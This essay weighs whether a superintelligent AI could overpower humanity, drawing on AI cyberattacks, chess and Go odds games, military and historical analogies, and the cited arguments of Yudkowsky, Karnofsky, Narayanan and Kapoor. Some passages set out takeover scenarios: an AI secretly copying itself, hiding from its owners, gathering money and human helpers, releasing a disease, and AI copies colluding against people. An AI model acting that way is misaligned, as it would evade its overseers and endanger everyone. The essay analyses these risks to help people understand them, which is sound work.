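Since September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with automated tools, many of which security testers had built to check their clients' systems. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. But the centre said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to notice, though those by future tools may be harder to detect.

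Old weaknesses can still do a lot of damage, because AI makes them cheap to find. Many organisations have got away with poor security because nobody had the time to look for their mistakes. Suppose a search takes $1,000 of an expert's time and the average target is worth $100 to a criminal, so the search isn't worth doing. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the average target becomes worth attacking, even with the same method.

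The centre was judging past attacks, most of which used cheap models, and the strongest models can do more. On 1 December the centre described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, on a practice network with no deliberately planted flaws. The centre advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

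Defenders have the same technology. The Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This should eventually leave fewer weaknesses to find, but attackers probably gain more in the short run, because a fix protects only the people who install it and automatic defences aren't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised.

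Breaking into a computer gives an attacker only what that computer holds or controls. That can be a great deal, such as a company's accounts or a factory's machines. The attacker gains less when people can disconnect the computer and restore its files from a copy, or run the machines by hand.

### How long things take

A fast mind gains most from steps that happen inside a computer. The table lists some typical waits and how long each would feel to a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human.

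| Step | Actual time | How long it would feel |
|---|---|---|
| One step of computation | a billionth of a second | a hundred-thousandth of a second |
| A message through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back | 0.2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| A typed reply from a person | 95 seconds | 11 days |
| A purchase with next-day delivery | 1 day | 27 years |
| Building a chip factory | about 3 years | 30,000 years |

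These delays add up when each step depends on the one before. A hundred typed replies in a row take a little over two and a half hours, and a hundred next-day deliveries take more than three months.

An AI could save time by doing things in parallel. If it needed to test a hundred parts and the tests didn't depend on one another, it could order all the parts at once and have them the next day. It could also do other work while it waited, or think hard enough beforehand to need three rounds of testing instead of thirty. And it could pay a contract manufacturer instead of building a factory. Contract manufacturers already make chips that other companies design, although production usually takes about three months.

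People face the same delays, so these would put an AI at a disadvantage only if it needed more physical steps than its opponents or had to start later. A human company that orders a part from the same supplier also has to wait until the next day, though the AI might use that time to plan more thoroughly how to use the part.

### Does it need a body?

Some people who worry about AI argue that having no body would hardly limit it. Presidents, generals and investors do most of their work by talking, writing and approving payments, while other people do the physical work. Semafor summarises the fear that an AI could likewise become dangerous by paying humans to act for it. Some people have taken such jobs through RentAHuman, at least trivial ones involving beer and pigeons.

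The usual reply is that powerful people's words have effect because institutions recognise their authority. Soldiers obey a general's order because they accept the general's rank, and they would ignore the same order from a stranger. A chief executive who loses the job is just as clever as before but can no longer sign the company's contracts.

The business trials support this reply. The AI Luna runs a shop, but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease (Keegan, 2026, *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*). In Anthropic's office shop, an employee convinced the AI that a colleague, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment put the original AI boss back. Running a shop well would not have given either AI a legal right to object.

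But people increasingly lend AIs their authority. Agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a software developer, who supplies the money and the legal identity. In another experiment, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell employees' belongings without the employees approving each deal. The deals counted because the employees had agreed beforehand to take part. An AI that runs a large company's purchasing has the company's credit and reputation behind every message it sends, until someone at the company withdraws them.

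Occasionally someone with no official standing achieves a great deal through a network. In 2008 a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin online, then worked on it with volunteers by email and on internet forums. Nakamoto stopped taking part around 2011, and nobody has proved who Nakamoto was. The idea and the software were enough to start a currency that was later worth more than a trillion dollars, but reaching that value took over a decade and depended on millions of people choosing to use it.

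## How far does being smarter help against those who have more resources?

In chess, skill can make up for a large shortage of pieces, and people have measured how large. Skill matters less when luck affects the outcome or when the side with more resources can refuse to play. Nobody has measured how much it would matter in a conflict between an AI and a government, so arguments about whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity rely on analogies and on assumptions about who else would have AI and how much control people would give the superintelligence.

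### Chess with a piece missing

Computers have been stronger than the best human chess players for about twenty years, so programmers now make games closer by having the computer start with fewer pieces, a handicap called "odds". The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network program, specially made to play this way.

Chess ratings make the results comparable. If your rating is D points higher than your opponent's, your expected share of the points is

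1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above can expect about 91 per cent. A strong club player might have a rating of 2,000, a grandmaster 2,500 and the world's best player a little over 2,800.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela, a chess program, played humans and started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, that is the score expected of a player rated 2,321. Another chess program graded the moves for accuracy, and no human won a game with a score below 97 per cent.

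In a blitz challenge the following March, Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore it over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and only one, Jeffery Xiong, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

| What Leela gives up | Pace | Rating of an evenly matched human |
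|---|---|---|
| A knight | slow | about 2,600 |
| A rook | slow | about 2,400 |
| Two knights | slow | about 2,000 |
| A queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | about 2,600 |
| A rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | about 2,900 |

These are estimates, and the one for two knights is partly a guess. The two rook figures also show how much thinking time helps. In a 60-move game, the slow pace gives a human 24 times as long to think, and this lowered Leela's performance by about 600 points, or 130 for each doubling of the human's time. If a machine gained as much from each doubling, thinking 10,000 times faster would add about 1,700 points. It would probably gain less, because extra time usually helps less as play gets better.

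### Playing from behind

Playing well from a bad position is partly a separate skill from playing well in general. An ordinary chess engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts a knight down, it therefore rates every move as losing and gives little preference to moves that set the opponent a difficult problem. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight, according to a report listed in Gwern's *'AI chess' directory*. Four years later, a Leela network trained specially for such games started a knight down against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 (Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024)).

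The specialised bots avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. They also keep the position complicated, which gives the human more chances to go wrong. One player wrote in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* that facing Leela "feels like playing chess while tired". Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

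People can also give odds, but not as well as the chess engine Leela. According to Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024), Nakamura once played blitz on Chess.com while giving up his queen for little more than a knight or bishop, and eventually reached a rating of 2,300. Leela performed at about 3,040 on the same scale with a slightly larger handicap.

All these handicaps are small compared with the one an AI would face. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points of material, so Leela without its queen still has 77 per cent as much as its opponent. An AI that began with some rented servers would have a tiny fraction of what governments and companies own. Skill also stops helping when the disadvantage is large enough. In almost every position, a lone king against a king and queen loses by force within ten moves, and even a superintelligence could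 only delay the loss.

The weaker player can also aim for a draw. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2,080 on the website Lichess, replied to Kaufman's post with three draws against the rook-odds bot. Restrepo locked the pawns together so nothing could get through, then mostly moved the king back and forth until the game ended. Three games that a player chose to post aren't a fair sample. But people who already control most of the world's resources might also be satisfied with a position in which nothing changes, if they could find one.

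### Go, poker and luck

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins, usually at most nine between amateurs. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and won. The following year Lee Sedol played two games with two extra stones against the Korean program HanDol and won one of them. Professionals have traditionally guessed that even a perfect player could give them only three or four stones. If they are right, a superintelligence could be only slightly stronger than today's best programs, at least when measured in stones.

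A program that plays well in general can still play badly in some situations. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in a leading Go program, and this showed that the leading program often failed to respond when its opponent slowly surrounded a large group of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the trick and in 2023 used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs.

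The more luck affects results, the longer it takes for skill to show. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professionals by about five big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hundred hands. Over the same number of hands, luck typically moves a player's result in that form of poker by about 100 big blinds. A player with Pluribus's advantage has only a 52 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 hands, about 69 per cent after 10,000 and 94 per cent after 100,000. An AI that could make thousands of small attempts would therefore benefit from its skill much more reliably than one that had to risk everything on a single attempt.

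### Why wars and markets are different

Chess players take turns, see the whole board and know all the rules. Real conflicts lack these features, and some of the differences would help an AI. A club player who could make two moves every turn would beat the world champion, and a fast enough AI might act many times before people responded. It might also find a move that nobody else knew was possible.

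Other differences would help the side with more resources. During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of a battle in which everybody can shoot at everybody else. A larger army does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its strength grows with the square of its size:

strength = effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

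An army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective to be its enemy's equal. In a narrow pass where only a few can fight at once, ten times as effective would be enough. Real battles don't follow these ratios closely, and a clever commander tries to fight a small part of the enemy at a time, but the ratios show why a much better army can still lose to a larger one. People opposing an AI can also disconnect its computer or cut off its supplies, which a chess player can't do to win a game.

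In a market, the best decision depends on what other people will do, even if it is foolish. Economists study this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everybody reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all pick 0. But if ordinary players average 36, the winning number is 24, and 0 is too low. SUFE's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026) reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost games like this because they expected too much logic from their human opponents. Better training could probably correct this, since a model can learn how people actually play.

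Size is a harder limit, because even a good trading strategy works only up to a certain amount of money. The Medallion fund, run by the mathematician Jim Simons's company Renaissance Technologies, earned about 39 per cent a year after fees for three decades. At that rate, $100 million would grow to nearly $2 trillion in 30 years. But the fund stayed at around $10 billion and paid out its profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it.

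### Do clever people end up in charge?

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to earn more, but the link is weak. In 2007, Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and income, and roughly twice that between test scores and job status. With a correlation of 0.2, someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people would, on average, earn more than about 58 per cent of them.

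The pattern looks similar among people in high office, as Barak and Edelman's argument about leadership would predict. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in about the top 17 per cent on the cognitive test that Swedish men used to take before military service, which is well above average but far from the top.

This is weak evidence about AI. Income partly reflects what people want, and many clever people prefer teaching or mathematics to running a company. Some of the correlation may come from having well-off parents. The data also cover only the range of human ability. Still, the data do count against the idea that the cleverest person in a group ends up in control of it.

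Humans hold far more power than chimpanzees or any other animal, but greater intelligence is only part of the reason. People had brains about as large as ours for more than 200,000 years before they built a city, and their power grew mainly because they learned from one another and passed on tools and knowledge. An AI would inherit the knowledge people have written down, so it wouldn't have to repeat that history, but it wouldn't inherit the farms, factories and armies that people built with that knowledge.

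### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2020 essay that these conquests show that a tiny group with a modest advantage in technology and experience can take over a region.

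The Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés in the siege of the capital, where perhaps one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. Smallpox had swept through the city a few months earlier and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed. Without the allies and the disease, Cortés would probably have failed. The Aztecs had already driven him out of the capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men.

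The Spaniards' allies only partly weaken the comparison, because an AI could look for human allies too, and many groups would welcome a powerful friend against their rivals. Much of Cortés's skill lay in finding out who hated whom and using it. But the conquests are better evidence for the value of steel, horses and experience of earlier conquests than for the value of intelligence, since nobody has shown that the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered.

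People also remember the successful expeditions more than the failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons, and only four are known to have survived. An estimate of a small force's chances has to include failures like this one as well as successes like Cortés's.

### The case that the advantage would be decisive

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose to a superintelligence that wanted something incompatible with human survival. They compare this to playing a strong chess engine, where you can be confident that you will lose even though you can't predict the engine's moves. If you could predict them, you could play as well as it does. They think the weaker side is worse off in the real world than in chess, because people don't know all the rules of the real world.

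A superintelligence might win with something that looks harmless to us. Yudkowsky has often illustrated this with an air conditioner. If you sent the plans to a skilled craftsman a thousand years ago, he might manage to build one and still be amazed when cold air came out, because he wouldn't know that a gas cools as it expands. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also tells a story about an AI called Sable that secretly copies itself, gets money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on it. The story is only an example, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real superintelligence to find something better.

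In chess, people can reasonably predict that the stronger player will win without predicting the moves, because they know that the starting position is fair or nearly fair. The argument doesn't work from a lost position, such as a lone king against a queen. To apply it to the world, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that an AI starting with so few resources has a winning move, and that it can prepare this move without being stopped. Because people don't know all the rules of the real world, such a move is more likely than it is in chess, but this doesn't show that one exists.

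In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than capable humans. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the developer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Google. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could do research, earn money, break into computers and recruit people, and then build a base of their own that nobody could easily shut down.

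The figure for copies assumes a training run of about 10³⁰ operations and a mind that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, however, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and 10²⁶ operations would run only about 30,000 copies of such a mind for a year. But companies have since built far more hardware than one training run needs, and a gigawatt of H100 chips at peak efficiency could run about 14 million copies.

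If each H100 ran ten copies and cost $2 an hour to rent, a million copies would cost $200,000 an hour. An AI that hid from its owners would have to earn or steal that much, and the models that tried to run real businesses in 2026 could not cover their advertising costs. An AI that people were happy to run on their own machines wouldn't need to raise this money. Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes that nearly all the copies would be on the same side.

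### The case that power comes from elsewhere

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became powerful by using tools and that AI is another tool, so they compare AI with people using AI instead of people working alone. They expect advanced AI to do much of the work while people and organisations stay in control, with checking and directing AI becoming a growing part of people's jobs.

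Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give a misleading idea of how far AI could outdo people, because few other tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. As a test of this view, they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, now that AI has roughly caught up with superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions someone who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent with an AI forecaster, and accepts the claim while conceding that it could be luck. The persuasion prediction has held so far, because the studies in which AI did better than expert debaters asked people to change an opinion or give up a small bonus,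 not to do themselves serious harm.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position with more emphasis on how transformative AI will be. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of its effects. They accuse many technology executives, and some of those executives' fiercest critics, of assuming that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They also think the obstacles can be reduced. If drug trials are slow, the next step is to ask how to make them faster, which fits Amodei's view that many limiting factors can loosen.

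Kapoor and colleagues' argument is more convincing about benefits than about harm. A new medicine needs a regulator, a factory and patients who trust it, but a thief doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise itself, and hospitals that adopt technology slowly may be easier to attack. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that capable models will be widely available, and reply that society should become more resilient, so that no single failure does too much damage. That would help against many human criminals, but whether it would be enough against a superintelligence depends on how capable the superintelligence was.

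Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, raised other doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). One is that humanity's success comes from many people cooperating and sharing what they know, so an AI smarter than any one person hasn't necessarily overtaken humanity. Another is that people with good tools may be about as capable as an AI that acts on its own. A third is that people may not trust an independent AI, and would then give it less to control than they give a less able human.

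Grace also points out that similar reasoning would imply that large companies threaten humanity's survival. They can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, yet they have not destroyed humanity. But companies are made of people, who need clean air, can refuse orders and sometimes talk to journalists. A company run entirely by copies of one AI would lack those protections, so the comparison is reassuring only while humans do an essential part of the work.

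### Would the defenders have comparable AI?

Leela's record when starting without a rook depends on its human opponent playing alone. If the human could consult an equally good engine, the extra rook would win them nearly every game. Likewise, people who had their own AI and much more hardware should nearly always beat an AI that turned against them.

In late 2026 the leading AI companies were close enough in capability that no single system was without rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other, and separately found weaknesses in the same kind of cryptography.

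A system that improved itself quickly could still get far ahead before anybody matched it. The defenders also need AI that is really on their side. If the program guarding a power station is a copy of the one attacking it, both may have the same faults or goals. Yudkowsky has long argued that several superintelligences would make a deal and leave humans out of it. That isn't certain, since they would need a way to trust each other, but people can't count on rivalry between AIs for protection unless at least some of those AIs care what happens to them.

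Even if the side with more resources has an equally capable AI, that may not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. For example, a defender has to protect every town from an engineered disease, while an attacker needs to release it in only one. The defender then needs far more resources than the attacker, or a defence that works against many kinds of attack.

### When small advantages compound

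Suppose two gamblers bet on a series of rounds, and the cleverer one wins each round with a probability of 55 per cent. The clever gambler starts with 10 coins and the rich one with 1,270. If they bet one coin at a time until somebody has everything, the clever gambler's chance of winning it all is about

1 − (0.45/0.55)¹⁰ = 87 per cent

A gambler with no advantage in skill would have less than a one per cent chance. If the clever gambler has to bet everything each round, winning it all takes seven wins in a row, and the clever gambler's chance falls to 1.5 per cent.

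A small advantage can overcome an enormous difference in wealth if the poorer side can make many small bets and the richer side keeps playing. An AI that makes money honestly, a little at a time, might be in this position. An AI that attacks people is less likely to get many tries, because a failed attempt could get it shut down. A richer opponent such as a government can also stop playing, change the rules or notice the pattern after a few hundred bets.

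Compounding could be much faster if AI improved itself. Suppose an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and any number of them would fit within four years unless the AI hit some other limit. If each needs three times as much, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows down. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress speeds up only if research speed grows by a larger factor with each doubling than the amount of research needed.

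The evidence is mixed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, a loop of self-improvement would make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved very fast. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Narayanan, commenting on a chart from Anthropic about the automation of AI research, adds that companies whose AI writes nearly all their code have not become dramatically more productive, because people still do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

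Even so, Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, with no human step, could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and he suggests regulating that process directly. The two sides disagree more about how likely such a loop is and how soon it might start than about whether it would be dangerous.

### Would people hand over control?

An AI wouldn't have to defeat anyone who gave it authority willingly. For example, two firms might compete to supply the same goods. One lets its AI sign contracts at once, while at the other a manager takes a day to read each contract. If the AI's contracts are usually good, the slower firm loses customers, and its manager soon starts approving contracts unread.

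Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger, writing that if a human has to approve every AI decision, the human tends to approve them without checking, or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong, and giving each AI access only to what its job needs. These precautions are sensible, but they cost money and are easiest to drop when the AI has behaved well for years.

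A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether that could be called normal. Chief executives would still have power if they could dismiss the AI and knew enough to tell when to do so. They would lose much of that power, without anyone taking it by force, if they forgot how to run the company without the AI.

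The most plausible way for an AI to acquire large resources is for people to hand them over willingly, since this avoids nearly all the obstacles a secret attacker would face. It also gives people the most time to choose which decisions to keep for themselves, and to practise doing without the AI while they still know how.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the dispute comes from how people define intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. If intelligence means getting what you want, a superintelligence wins by definition, and we learn nothing about what clever thinking can do. Defining it as skill at thinking lets us use evidence to settle how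 it relates to power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison has the opposite problem. They say AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. That is nearly true by definition if the AI does what those people want, because they can always use its answer. But this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that refuses to help or gives misleading answers. The word "normal" also causes confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity as normal, and have had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

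People also mean different things by power. *Three Notions of “Power”* distinguishes dominance, the power to give orders that others obey, as in a hierarchy, from bargaining power, which is having things that others will trade for. It predicts that a capable AI will rely much less on dominance than people imagine. An AI that owned half the world's factories and broke no law would have a lot of bargaining power but not dominance.

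The remaining disagreements are about facts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of superintelligence include claims about the direction, speed and scale of change, so someone can accept that AI will automate much of its own research and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. Companies and governments could now measure how quickly research gets harder, how far the best AI is ahead of the next best, and how often people override an AI's advice. Whether a superintelligence could win from a very weak starting position is much harder to test safely, and chess offers only limited help, because even the best engine cannot win with just a king.
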